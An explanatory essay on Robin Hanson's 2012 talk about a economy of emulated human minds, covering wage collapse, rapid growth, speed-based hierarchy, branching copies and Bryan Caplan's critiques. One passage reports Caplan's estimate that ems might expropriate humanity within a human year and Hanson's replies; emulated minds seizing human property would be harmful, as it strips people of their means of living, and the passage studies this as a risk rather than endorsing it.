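# Robin Hanson's 2012 talk on a society of emulated minds

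## The talk and its assumptions

Robin Hanson's *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (2012) is a talk about what work, cities and social life would be like if software copies of human brains did most jobs. Hanson, an American economist, assumed that such copies exist and asked what ordinary economics implies about a world with them. He gave the talk at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco on 14 October 2012 and then took questions from the audience. He later developed the subject into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016).

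The Singularity Summit was a yearly two-day conference on science, technology and the future. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit then called the Singularity Institute, founded it in 2006 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, according to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*. The Kurzweil Library's announcement of the 2012 event, *Singularity Summit 2012* (2012), follows the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge in defining the "Singularity" as greater-than-human intelligence in computers or in augmented humans. The institute ran the event, and MIRI's *November 2012 Newsletter* (2012) put attendance at the Masonic Center at over 600.

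Two other sessions place Hanson's talk on day two. Daniel Kahneman's *Q&A* (2012) opened that day, and Hanson comes three places after Kahneman in MIRI's list of talks. In *Who's Afraid of First Movers?* (2012), Vinge mentioned Hanson among the speakers from "earlier today".

Hanson teaches economics at George Mason University. He has a doctorate in social science and master's degrees in physics and philosophy, and George Mason University's *Robin D. Hanson* also lists nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. Economists know him mainly for prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. He has worked on these since 1988 (the moderator in San Francisco said 1998, apparently a slip). He was also a research associate of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and attended its 2007 workshop on whether anyone could copy a brain into software.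 The workshop's report cites his work on the economics of copyable brains from as early as 1994, so the material was not new in 2012. A commenter in *link singularity summit talks*, a thread on the LessWrong forum, called the talk basically the same as his earlier lecture "Upload Economics 101", which had gone into somewhat more depth.

### What whole brain emulation is

Whole brain emulation, or "uploading", means making a computer model of a particular brain that gives the same outputs as that brain for the same inputs. Hanson said this would require three technologies. Computers must be plentiful, fast and able to work in parallel. Scanners must show brain tissue in fine spatial and chemical detail. Neuroscientists must have a good enough model of every type of brain cell, meaning a rule for how that type turns incoming signals into outgoing signals and changes in its own internal state.

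With those, technicians would scan a brain, pick the right model for each cell, and adjust it to fit the scan of that cell. They would then connect the models as the cells were connected in the original brain, and run the result. If the cell models are good enough, the emulation should behave as the person would. It would answer when you talked to it, and it might do a job if you gave it enough reason to. Hanson calls such a running emulation an "em".

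This recipe doesn't require a theory of how brains think. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the report from the Oxford workshop, treats this as an important hypothesis of the field. Under this hypothesis, engineers need a database of low-level facts about the brain and the local rules that move it from one moment to the next, and could have both without understanding how intelligence arises.

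Sandberg and Bostrom also distinguish an emulation from a simulation. If x(t) is the brain's state at time t and I is its input, then its next state is x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A program simulates the brain if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it produces the same outputs to within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if its own update rule is also f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This definition is probably too strict, because brains are likely to be chaotic and tiny differences at the start would grow. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise.

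*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the distinction with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well, but if it is asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing. Vinge made a related point when a listener asked him about uploads. He said that a general AI with enough biographical detail could probably convince a lot of people that it was somebody's upload.

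Hanson's definition mentions only inputs and outputs, which is probably enough for an economist, since an employer pays for what a worker does. But his cell-by-cell method, if it worked, would produce an emulation in the stricter sense. That seems to matter for his purposes too, because he needs workers who can cope with jobs and surroundings the original person never met, and a good imitation of past behaviour might fail in those conditions.

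### What Hanson set aside

Hanson began by telling the audience that he would not discuss the questions people have argued about for years, such as whether an upload would really be you, whether it would be conscious, and whether and when anyone could build one. He returned to consciousness only to say that humans may not think of ems as conscious, and that this "hardly matters" for describing the ems' own world. Setting the question aside is reasonable for predicting wages and the size of firms, because these depend on what ems do. Whether such a world is good or bad, however, depends a great deal on whether ems feel anything.

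He was more willing to estimate the timing elsewhere. He gave a version of the lecture in Washington that December, and its abstract, in PSW Science's *The 2,308th Meeting of the Society* (2012), puts the arrival of ems "sometime in roughly a century". According to the minutes, he thought the technology might be possible by mid-century.

Whether brain emulation is feasible is still an open question in 2026, and the three technologies it requires have advanced at very different rates. Computing is the furthest along. *CerebroSim* (2026) presents a simulator that handles 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, on a single supercomputer. That number is within the usual range of estimates for a human brain. Scanning is far behind. Zanichelli and colleagues found complete wiring diagrams only for small animals such as the roundworm and the fruit fly. The largest human sample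 at that resolution was about one cubic millimetre of cortex, and researchers had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Since nobody has mapped a whole human brain, no human-sized simulation can yet have a particular person's wiring.

Cell models may be the hardest part to judge. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes a working model of the entire fruit fly brain, with 127,400 neurons and more than 50 million connections, but notes that its neurons are highly simplified. When a new map of the fly's nervous system set off a wave of online demonstrations, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault cautioned in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that "we have not uploaded flies". No one knows how much detail is enough. Most participants in the Oxford workshop guessed at a level somewhere between the firing of individual cells and the chemistry inside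 them, and Sandberg and Bostrom warned that emulation may be infeasible if there is no level below which detail can be ignored. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still listed the question as unresolved. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), a research roadmap, puts a functional digital twin of the human brain twenty years away, which is, if anything, sooner than the century in Hanson's abstract.

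### The simplifying assumptions

Hanson also assumed that each em is an opaque box, which its owner can only choose to run or not run. Nobody can take a part from one em and fit it to another, merge two copies once their experiences have diverged, or extract a musician's musical ability and use it alone. He made this assumption to stay in an early era, when things are simpler. It fits the way ems are made, since engineers who copy a brain without understanding it would not know how to separate its parts. Much of the rest of the talk depends on this assumption, because as long as nobody can rearrange a mind, ems stay recognisably human and what social scientists know about humans still applies to them.

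The first questioner challenged this assumption. He asked whether technology would end in a single great individual, much as a hive is more of an individual than any one bee, and suggested that the Internet was already pushing people that way. Hanson answered that humans are already a very social species, specialising and coordinating far more than most others, and that ems would continue in the same way, with many strong units of organisation. He then largely conceded the point. People might later find ways to break minds into parts and recombine them, which would make it hard to say what an individual is. Something like a merger would probably happen eventually, "but not yet". He did not estimate how long the early era would last. This omission matters because an economy that grows as fast as the one he describes might also get through its early era quickly, at least in calendar time.

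Hanson next assumed that markets are competitive and governments regulate them lightly, so that supply and demand set prices. He chose this assumption because economists predict best in competitive settings and use the competitive case as a reference point when they discuss regulation. To work out what a minimum wage for ems would do, for instance, one first has to know what ems would earn without it. He made clear that he was not claiming that there should be no regulation, or that nobody would gain concentrated power. *The Age of Em* gives much the same reason in more general terms, explaining that its scenario uses values that are either the most likely or simple enough to support further analysis.

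The em world might not end up near a competitive market, even if that market is a reasonable reference point. Governments might well intervene heavily in such a disruptive technology. The scenario itself is also in some tension with the assumption of competition, because Hanson expected each type of task to draw on a limited number of trained originals, and a few suppliers can sometimes keep prices higher than many could.

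Hanson also set the scenario after the transition, once things have "settled down a bit", so he didn't have to predict the first years, when people would be surprised by the change or would not yet have noticed it. This was a natural choice for him, because standard economic models work best when everyone has had time to adjust to the prices they face. But it left him with little to say about how the world gets to that point, which many listeners might have cared about more. He thought this economy could double every month or faster, so "settled" must mean that people have adapted to change that is still going on.

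Hanson assumed throughout that standard economics, and social science more broadly, would still work. He said he was trying to be conservative and had no wish to be contrarian or original. The technology would be the only strange ingredient. If that is right, other social scientists who start from the same premises should reach much the same conclusions. According to the minutes of PSW Science, he hoped most of them would agree with how he had applied their methods.

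Vinge, who was also at the Summit, doubted that such forecasting was possible. He had long held that we could not understand a world with superhuman intelligence, let alone predict it, even if a friend could somehow visit it and report back. He cited Hanson's talk as a sign of how strange things were getting. Ems let Hanson avoid this objection, at least for a while, because they have human minds, which economists already have theories about. The same approach would not work for an AI whose mind was nothing like ours.

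(He added one more assumption partway through, that the cost of running an em rises in proportion to its speed, which matters for his picture of firms and cities.)

### Three layers of conclusions

Hanson sorted his conclusions by how much a listener has to assume to reach them.

Some of Hanson's predictions assume only a large, rich future and don't depend on thinking machines. Organisations would get bigger as people find better ways to run them. Art would split into more genres, with better work in each. Hanson called these generic predictions of a big world. They seem fairly safe, but not very informative about ems.

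Other conclusions require robots, a term Hanson used broadly for machines that factories can make, that can replace people in most of their work, and whose software their owners can copy. The software need not come from a brain. A robot is potentially immortal in the way a house is, since it lasts only as long as somebody is able and willing to pay for repairs. It can also travel over a communication line by sending the bits that describe it to another body. Hanson's claims about falling wages and very fast growth also require robots in this sense.

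The remaining conclusions, which took up most of the talk, depend on ems in particular. Hanson assumes that ems remember being human and have the usual human traits, such as falling in love, arguing and gossiping. Firms looking for a profit would scan and copy the people who make the best workers, so ems would not be a fair sample of humanity. There would be little demand for children, since it is easier to copy an adult and retrain the copy. If a few hundred people out of seven billion end up supplying most of the population, in trillions of copies, everybody would know everybody again, roughly as in a band of foragers. An em who walks into a meeting and finds one of seven trillion Georges may never have met that copy, but would know his history, his personality and what he likes.

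This sorting lets a sceptic reject part of the talk and keep the rest. Someone who believes that brain scanning will never work, but that AI will arrive some other way, has to give up George but can keep the immortal machines. The layers are not entirely separate, though, because the conclusions about ems also depend on the opaque box. If engineers could edit minds, a firm would not have to put up with gossip or any other human trait that interfered with work.

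## What cheap copying does to wages and growth

Hanson's two main economic predictions are that wages would fall a long way and the economy would grow very fast. Both follow from how easily an owner can copy a robot of any kind. Training a human takes all of childhood and early adulthood and produces one worker. Once a firm has trained one robot, it can make a million copies that can start work immediately.

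### How copying lowers pay

Suppose a job pays much more than it costs to run a robot that can do it. The owner of a trained robot can make another copy, rent hardware for it and keep the difference, and so can every rival. Each new copy adds to the supply of labor and lowers the pay, until the pay is close to the cost of the hardware and copying is no longer profitable. Employers can then get work as good as a human's at that price. Hanson therefore said that human wages would have to fall to the cost of the competing machines, and that only "very draconian intervention globally" could stop this.

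Most people would not want to be copied in order to work for a bare living, and ems might refuse. Hanson had addressed this objection in *If Uploads Come First*, a 1994 essay for the magazine *Extropy*. He imagined an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't care whether there are more people like her. Somebody offers to pay for a copy, which would start from scratch while the original kept her spouse, job and possessions. She would plausibly agree if she thought the copy would find its life worth living, which it might if its wages covered some minimum standard of living. She might agree even if the copy had to borrow the price of its brain and body, so long as it could expect to repay the loan.

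Her copies would reason as she does, so the copying would go on until contract lawyers earned about the minimum she would accept. Other lawyers would have to compete with her even if they found the idea repellent. If 9,999 lawyers in 10,000 refused and one was willing to live on a fifth of the usual fee, the fee would still fall to about that level. There would then be more contract lawyers than before, but many of the old ones would have lost their work, and a large part of the profession would be copies of her.

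Hanson noted that wages would fall only if enough people were willing to copy themselves that they couldn't conspire to keep their pay up. He also thought that some families of copies might limit their own numbers to recover the cost of training. The talk suggests that this could be limited by competition, because some people might let anyone copy them for the price of the hardware, and everyone else could then charge only for being better than them. Wages would also fall unevenly at first. Early uploads without good bodies would threaten programmers before janitors, and a million identical minds might do badly in trades that need variety of thought.

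In his 1994 essay, Hanson considered two possible floors for pay. Pay might stop falling when no capable upload thought another copy worth making, or only when workers could not cover their expenses on less. He expected pay to fall close to the second, lower floor, because uploads willing to copy themselves at low pay would soon outnumber the rest, and their copies would inherit their values. He did not expect uploads to become as poor as possible, because those who copied themselves recklessly would lose out in the long run, and comforts that made workers more productive would survive.

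The wage is a subsistence wage in this sense, though Hanson did not use that phrase in the talk. In a 2016 reply to a reader on the economics blog Econlib, he listed computers, energy, cooling, structure and communication as the things ems need to subsist. An em at subsistence spends nearly all its pay on hardware bills, but it need not be hungry or ill. The same wage could be far too little for a human, who has to pay for food and housing, and Hanson did say that humans could no longer survive on their wages.

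The wage floor would also fall as computing got cheaper, because an em would cost less to run and competition would then lower its wages. An audience member asked whether, given falling computing prices, one should copy oneself now or wait a year and make two copies for the same money. Hanson agreed that the price of running an em would fall, and thought a unit of computation might serve as a currency, but he did not say whether to wait. Presumably, as with any computer, buying now makes sense if the machine would earn more in the meantime than the buyer would save by waiting.

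Wages have risen for two centuries while machines replaced workers, so a sceptic could doubt that ems would lower them. Hanson addressed this objection in his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*. Machines replace people in some tasks, but they also raise the value of the tasks that remain. Cars lowered the pay of saddle makers and raised the pay of machinists and designers. So far the gains have mostly been larger than the losses. He compared human tasks to a landscape and machine ability to a rising sea. If the landscape has a wide plateau, a small further rise can flood a huge number of jobs. Ems would produce such a plateau, since a copy of a human brain should be about as good as a human at most things. Pay could still rise in any jobs that stayed above water, such as those where rich customers insist on a real person.

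### What growth models imply about pay

Economists have since formally studied the same question for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do every task people can. Ems would nearly meet this definition.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank all tasks by complexity and assume that machines automate the simplest first. With K units of capital and L of labour, labour is scarce and earns more than capital while the automated share of tasks is below K/(K + L). Past that point output is Y = A(K + L), where A is the level of technology, so wages equal the return on capital. In an example with ten times as much capital as labour, wages climb until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then drop by about 85% before automation is complete. Wages can hold up for a time if capital accumulates quickly, and might even rise forever if there is a long enough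 tail of tasks too complex for any machine, but an em economy has no such tail.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a similar formula but a more cheerful conclusion. In the long run, a worker with skill s earns W(s) = A × CEU(s), where CEU(s) is the amount of computing needed to replicate that worker and A is now the value of a unit of computing. This is almost exactly Hanson's claim. The wage can be lower, possibly much lower, if the worker's skill is used for work that isn't worth automating. Labour's share of income goes to zero as computing grows, yet Restrepo proves that total wages end up no lower than they were before AGI. If a small group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced as people used to, total output could not rise, because a competitive economy already arranges work to maximise output. The group must therefore earn at least as much outside the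 zone as it could produce inside.

The two results are more compatible than they seem. An em and a human doing the same work would earn the same wage, but the em has to spend all of it on hardware and so lives at subsistence, while the human keeps it. Cheap hardware alone does not impoverish the human, because what the hardware produces also gets cheaper.

The human does lose if something besides computing and human skill is scarce. Restrepo assumes that these are the only scarce inputs, and grants that the proof about wages fails otherwise, though wages and returns to land taken together would still rise. People without land could still be worse off. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) describes a preindustrial economy in which land was fixed and the population grew until people earned just enough to survive. Ems could multiply much faster, and land would still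 be fixed. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource such as minerals to their model, growth eventually stalls and wages collapse.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, raise the same worry about materials. They also point out that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, which is of little use to today's workers because they already work in a partly automated economy. They doubt that workers would still receive the value of what they produce if the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power.

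The prediction about em wages holds up well. The prediction that humans could not live on their wages seems less robust than Hanson made it sound, because it also assumes scarce land, energy or materials, in addition to cheap copies. Such scarcity is quite likely on a crowded planet.

### Why growth would speed up

The last questioner in San Francisco asked whether falling wages contradict rapid growth. Hanson said they do not, because the population would rise much faster than wages fell. If pay halves while the number of workers quadruples, total pay doubles.

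Hanson argued that factories can now make machines quickly, but nobody can make people quickly. A worker with a thousand machines is not much more productive than one with five hundred, so extra machines soon add little without more people to use them. This limit disappears once factories make the workers too. The IEEE Spectrum article adds that the cost of computing has long fallen faster than the economy has grown, so if computers were the workers, the cost of labour would fall at that faster rate. Computers would then improve even faster, because more people would be using and developing them. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* similarly says that for the economy to double in much less than 10 to 20 years, fertility would have to change radically, unless machines can substitute for human labour.

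It is harder to estimate how much faster the economy would grow. In the talk, Hanson said that it doubled every 1,000 years under farming and doubles every 15 years today, and that with robots it could double in a month, a week or even less. He had explained the method behind such figures in 2008, which is to assume that the next change of era will speed up growth by about as much as the last two did.

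| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the era before |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250-fold |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60-fold |
| Next era, at 60-fold | 3 months | 60-fold |
| Next era, at 250-fold | 3 weeks | 250-fold |

The last two rows divide 15 years by 60 and by 250. The article instead gives "a week to a month", which does not follow, because a month would need a 180-fold speed-up and a week about 780-fold. The figure may be left over from Hanson's earlier work. According to *Phase Shifts*, an essay that discusses that work, the industrial economy would soon be doubling every six years. Dividing six years by 60 to 250 gives nine days to five weeks.

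The slip matters less than the small sample of only two transitions. Hanson's estimates have also varied. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) gave a range of one month to four years. In *The Age of Em*, he called the method a weak clue, though one of the few available, and used one month as his working figure.

The book's second argument doesn't rely on history. Some 3D printers can print about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, a printer could reproduce itself in about five weeks. The speed at which machines can reproduce is at least the right quantity to estimate, since in Restrepo's basic model output grows exactly as fast as the stock of computing hardware. But somebody else supplies the materials and power for a printer in a workshop.

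Economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, reviewed the book on Econlib and called its prediction that the economy would double monthly its "single craziest claim". He listed zoning, regulation, natural resources and location among hundreds of possible bottlenecks, and said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the growth rate. Hanson replied on his blog Overcoming Bias, in *Caplan on Age of Em* (2016), that one could have said the same before farming or industry. He wrote that obstacles probably did delay those eras, but people eventually overcame them, and that a city or nation has a strong incentive to remove such obstacles because it might quickly dominate the world. Caplan answered on Econlib (2016) that monthly doubling would require overcoming an "accelerating series of bottlenecks", and that even if ems arrived, giving it one chance in a million would be generous.

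Hanson's historical point counts against odds that low, since growth has sped up enormously before, but it doesn't address the accelerating series. Ems could speed up planning and paperwork, but they couldn't make concrete set faster. Monthly doubling for two years would make the economy almost 17 million times as large. Korinek and Suh simulate full automation within five or twenty years and get growth about ten times faster than usual. Applied to Hanson's 15-year doubling time, that would mean a doubling every eighteen months, which is much faster than Caplan expects but much slower than Hanson does.

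A questioner at the Summit worried that such growth would tear the system apart and that the transition would be very hard to manage. Hanson replied that if people can't handle some kinds of change, growth will be slower, because the economy can grow only as fast as we can adapt. He admitted he was assuming that ems find ways to adapt, and said he would otherwise have to predict a lower rate. His monthly figure therefore depends on ems adapting, which the questioner doubted. His reply also assumes that an economy near its limit slows down, when it might instead overshoot and crash.

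### Humans as investors and retirees

If humans can't live on wages, they need to own something. Hanson said that land, shares and other assets would become very valuable, and that a portfolio would grow with the economy, so that a little initial wealth would soon be enough to live on comfortably.

If the economy doubles every month, a holding that keeps pace with it grows by a factor of 2¹² = 4,096 in a year, so 10,000 dollars becomes about 41 million. This assumes that the owner spends nothing and that nobody takes the property.

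The condition on spending is the easiest to relax. If prices hold steady, someone whose wealth doubles every month can spend 3,000 dollars at the end of each month and still get richer, provided they start with more than 3,000 dollars. Someone who starts with 2,500 runs out in the third month, and someone who starts with nothing has no wealth to grow. Matching the economy's growth is harder than it sounds, because much of the growth might take place in new firms that existing shareholders don't own. The 1994 essay therefore advises readers to diversify, and even to look for ways to sell shares in their future wages. *The Economic Implications of Intelligent Machines* (2009) quotes a similar condition from Hanson's other work, that human incomes may rise rapidly "if humans retain a constant fraction of capital".

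That condition applies to humans as a group, and many people own very little. In 1994 Hanson proposed taxing uploads and their copies rather than banning them, and paying the proceeds to those who would otherwise lose. He noted that, per head, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich.

Secure property is the condition that Hanson and Caplan argued about. Hanson argued for it by comparing the position humans could hope to have in the em world to that of retirees today. He told the audience that we could kill all the retirees and take their things, but we don't, partly because it would threaten the social infrastructure that everybody else relies on.

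Caplan objected that ems live through millennia in one human year, so even a 0.5% chance per generation that they expropriate humanity becomes about 40% per human year. The arithmetic is right for about a hundred generations (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39), but it treats each generation's risk as independent. If the danger depends mostly on whether the institutions are sound from the start, a long peace would be evidence that they are, and the total risk would be lower. Caplan expected the opposite, arguing in a later summary on Econlib that ems would develop a separate identity within a few generations, while humans contributed nothing and still held most of the wealth.

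Hanson did not dispute the calculation. He replied in Overcoming Bias that "a reasonable hope" is not the same as "don't worry", and that he could say little about what happens after the em era, which lasts a year or two. His 1994 essay gives Caplan some support, since it holds that the best protection is to let uploads live and work among ordinary people because violence is more common between groups that live apart. Yet in the book most humans live far from the em cities. Hanson also acknowledged in the book that the comparison with retirees has a weakness, because workers today expect to retire but ems do not expect to become human.

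### Who gets copied

An em's hardware costs about the same whoever runs on it. If one engineer does a tenth more work than another on the same computer, a firm has no reason to rent the computer for the second. Among humans, the second engineer still finds a job because the first can only be in one place. With ems, firms could copy the first engineer instead, which is why Hanson expected only a few hundred originals. Firms would pick the smartest, most conscientious and most adaptable people they could find.

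Being scanned early might matter as much as talent. Hanson suggested in his 1994 essay that if scanning a brain costs far more than copying an em, the first few dozen uploads could gain so much experience that their copies fill almost every kind of job. He thought delay would make this concentration worse, because computers would be cheaper and faster by the time anyone used them for uploads. He concluded that people who care about equality might want the technology sooner.

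Caplan accepted that a tiny group would be copied but disagreed about which one. He asked why firms wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life, and motivate them by threats. He argued that employers rarely use pain today because free workers would quit, whereas Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not quit, worked in fear of execution and got results. He added that owners would know very accurately what each em could do, so they could set harsh quotas without punishing many workers.

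In Overcoming Bias, Hanson answered that threats of pain seem to work only for the most routine and physical labour. He thought the best guide to ems is the few hundred most productive people alive, who aren't driven by fear of pain. He granted that ems might be more submissive and hard-working than we are, but noted that past humans varied too. Men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and we still understand them by analogy with ourselves. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he said he had searched the productivity research and found nothing to suggest that robot-like workers or tortured slaves do best in modern jobs, and he asked Caplan for citations. According to *Caplan Debate Status*, Caplan pointed him to the literature on the economics of slavery, but Hanson still found no rationale for the claim there.

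Hanson has the better evidence about free workers, but as Caplan said, it comes from people who can leave. Hanson was also closer to Caplan's view in his 1994 essay than in his later replies. In the essay, he expected investors to seek out capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", since they would be the most likely to repay their loans.

This disagreement has little effect on the argument about pay. In *My Questions For Bryan*, Hanson wrote that he couldn't see how low wages and fast growth depend on how robot-like the ems are, and that seems right. An enslaved em earns no wage, but its owner still has to pay for the hardware, so human workers compete against the same price either way. The disagreement matters more for the friendships, teams and leisure that Hanson went on to describe, because workers chosen for having no personal life would have little use for them.

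## How running speed and copying shape firms, cities and social life

An em can run faster or slower than a human brain. Hanson thought its cost would stay roughly proportional to its speed up to perhaps ten million times human speed. He explained on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show that a brain does many things in parallel, so adding processors can make the same brain run faster.

If the cost of running an em is proportional to its speed, an hour of its experience costs the same at any speed. Running one em at 100 times human speed for a day then costs as much as running 100 copies at human speed for a day, and produces about as many hours of work. The fast em remembers everything it did but ages 100 days. The copies age one day each and can be in 100 places, but none of them knows what the others learned.

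### Bodies and meetings

A person's fastest reaction takes about a tenth of a second, and human body parts don't move back and forth much more than ten times a second. Hanson took these two limits to be matched, so an em that runs 16 times faster would feel comfortable in a body 16 times shorter. This rule works for limbs if motors drive them at the same top speed regardless of length. A limb that swings freely, like a pendulum, would have to be 256 times shorter to swing 16 times faster.

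Most ems would have no use for such a body. Hanson guessed that about 20% of work would be physical and that the rest would take place in comfortable virtual offices. Two ems can share a virtual room while their brains stay where they are, provided that neither notices the delay in the signals between them. If an em runs k times faster than a human, its reaction time is 0.1/k seconds. Within that time a signal has to reach the other brain and the response has to come back, so the greatest distance is

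d = (c × 0.1 s) / (2k),

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second. Hanson gave only the distances, but the formula reproduces them closely. The body heights below assume a person 1.7 m tall.

| Speed factor | Calendar length of a subjective year | Matching body height | Meeting distance from the formula | Distance in the talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 1 year | 1.7 m | 15,000 km | the Earth or larger |
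| 16x | 22.8 days | 11 cm | 940 km | 1,000 km |
| 256x | 34 hours | 7 mm | 59 km | 60 km |
| 16 million x | 2 seconds | 0.0001 mm | 94 cm | 1 m |

The last row looks doubtful because it lies slightly above the range in which Hanson assumed proportional costs, and he said a metre is very little space for the hardware. A human brain uses about 20 watts, and sixteen million times that is 320 megawatts, the output of a power station, for a single em. Unless computers become far more energy-efficient than brains, it is hard to see how anyone would cool the hardware.

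### Few cities, with the fastest ems at the centre

Travel limits the size of human cities, because getting into and around the centre takes time and money. Ems who meet in virtual reality don't have to travel, so their cities could grow much larger before crowding cancelled the advantages of being close together. Fast ems would also need to be close to each other. Hanson therefore expected most ems to live in a few large cities made of concentric rings, with the fastest at the centre and slower ones further out. Space at the centre would be scarce, so a fast em would pay high rent on top of its hardware bill.

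The argument depends on how fast most ems run. At 16x, an em could meet anyone within 940 km and would have little reason to live in a city. At 1,000x, the speed Hanson later treated as typical, that distance falls to 15 km, and a dense city makes sense. Packed hardware also needs power and cooling, so heat might limit em cities much as traffic limits ours.

### Why speed becomes rank

Hanson expected ems to form distinct speed classes, because they would want to run at about the same speed as the people they work and socialise with. Those who deal with humans would run at human speed. For other ems, speed would depend on the job, since a small machine with fast-moving parts needs a fast mind to control it, while a slow mind can control a supertanker. Two groups racing to finish a piece of software would both run as fast as they could, and the race would end almost immediately, after both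 had spent a lot of money.

Hanson summed up speed as "high class, high status". Fast ems would tend to be bosses. They would also be richer, subjectively older and better located, and they would host the meetings. He expected them to win arguments too, presumably because they could think for longer between remarks.

The world would also seem more stable to the fastest ems. If the economy doubles every week, an em running at about 50,000x experiences a thousand years between doublings. An em at 16x experiences less than four months, and would have to run at nearly 800x for growth to feel as slow as it does today.

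An audience member found it strange that bosses would be both very fast and tiny, and asked where a tiny boss's circuitry would go. He thought the fastest ems would be entirely virtual and compete for processor cores close to other important cores, like New York City compressed into a server room. Hanson largely agreed, and said that a physical body would suit its task. A worker in a nano-factory might need a very small one, but in a virtual room the boss would look the same size as everyone else. An em's rank would show in how much hardware it used and where that hardware was. If a boss chose a tiny body, anyone meeting the boss in person would need one too.

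### One boss in place of 21

Speed could also change how firms work. Hanson showed a chart of a 341-person firm in which every four workers share a boss, every four of those bosses share another, and the pattern repeats up to one person at the top. The firm has 256 workers and 64 line managers, with 16, 4 and 1 people at the three levels above them. In firms like this, the people at the top spend most of their time in meetings and still struggle to coordinate everyone below.

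In Hanson's example, one em running 21 times faster replaces a firm's top 21 managers. It can work as many hours as all 21 did, without the meetings they needed with each other. Line managers temporarily speed up to meet with it. An hour-long meeting at that speed takes just under three minutes by the clock, so the em could meet with each of the 64 line managers for an hour in about three hours of clock time. News from the workers would pass through one level of managers to reach the top, instead of three. Hanson concluded that firms could stay coordinated at a larger scale, and would presumably grow larger.

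Replacing 21 managers with one boss at 21 times human speed leaves the processing bill unchanged, because the boss and the other 320 ems still use as much processing as 341 ems at human speed. The firm gains only in coordination. But the boss ages 21 years in every calendar year, so it would finish a 40-year career in less than two. The firm would then need a successor, perhaps a younger copy with none of the boss's memories of the job. With only one boss, the firm would also lose whatever it gained from having 21 managers who knew different things.

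It is less clear why the workers should stay slow. Sixteen workers at 16 times human speed do as many hours of work as 256 at human speed, and they need only four line managers and one boss. The firm then has only 21 ems, so there are far fewer minds to store and coordinate. Some firms would still want many slow workers because their work needs many different skills, has to match the pace of customers and machines, or isn't worth the rent near a city centre. But for ordinary office work, a small, fast firm looks at least as good as the one Hanson described.

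### Lives that branch

A human life follows a single path from birth to death, but an em's life could branch. In the simplest case, an em makes a copy to stand in line at a government office. The copy does the errand and ends after an hour or a day, while the original carries on. (*The Age of Em* calls such a copy a "spur".) In other cases, nobody knows in advance which branches will do best, and some copies leave many descendants while others go out of date.

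Hanson gave the example of a software designer with a large project. The designer decides on the main modules and how they connect, then splits into one copy per module. Each copy divides its module into smaller ones and splits again. Once the copies have tested their parts, most of them end, and one remains to test the next larger part. This repeats until a single designer is left who has written the whole system.

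The surviving designer remembers writing very little of the system, because copies that have diverged can't be merged. If the system has ten modules of ten parts each, 100 copies write the parts and the survivor remembers writing one. It must learn about the other 99 from notes and tests, though it would probably find them easy to follow because copies that think exactly as it does wrote them. A single designer running 100 times faster would cost about the same and remember writing every part. Splitting is the better choice if the designer doesn't want to age 100 times faster, or if the work has to happen in many places.

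Running faster wouldn't help Hanson's plumber much, since pipes and customers don't speed up. Instead, the plumber splits into 1,000 copies each morning, and each copy does a two-hour job. Then 999 of them end, and the last has the rest of the day off. If a waking day lasts 16 hours, the survivor has 14 hours of leisure and remembers working 12.5% of the day. Altogether, though, the copies have worked 2,000 of their 2,014 waking hours, or 99.3%.

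This arrangement would be very competitive. An em who works eight hours a day but runs for 24 has to earn three hours of hardware costs in every hour of work. The plumber's copies run for a total of 2,022 hours, including the survivor's sleep, and work for 2,000 of them, so they can charge barely more than the hardware cost of their working hours. If such plumbers were common, ems with ordinary working lives could not match their prices.

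The plan also depends on how ems feel about ending. Hanson thought an em would accept it, because the copy had split off only an hour earlier and the original gets more done. But the copies all begin the morning with the same memories, and 999 of them have two hours left. The plan works if they see this as forgetting a morning, but if they see it as dying, they may refuse or work badly. Whether a copy is really you, a question Hanson had set aside at the start, therefore matters for the economics, although firms could look for people who don't mind ending.

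A reader of Overcoming Bias went further and argued that ems would not have continuous lives. Firms would start a mind for each task and delete it afterwards, and any em that insisted on continuing would lose out to others that did not. This is plausible for short, standard tasks, but less so for work that takes months and builds on what the worker learned last week, because a copy that starts from the same state each time keeps nothing it learned before.

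### Leisure, retirement and teams

Ems could also change speed between work and rest. Hanson pointed out that an em could take a whole day off and be back in two minutes, which colleagues would find convenient. That requires a speed of 720x, but the day uses no more computing than a day off at human speed.

Hanson suggested that an em who was no longer useful could retire by running at a thousandth of its former speed, for a thousandth of the cost, and watch the future arrive very quickly. He proposed this partly because ems might find frequent endings stressful.

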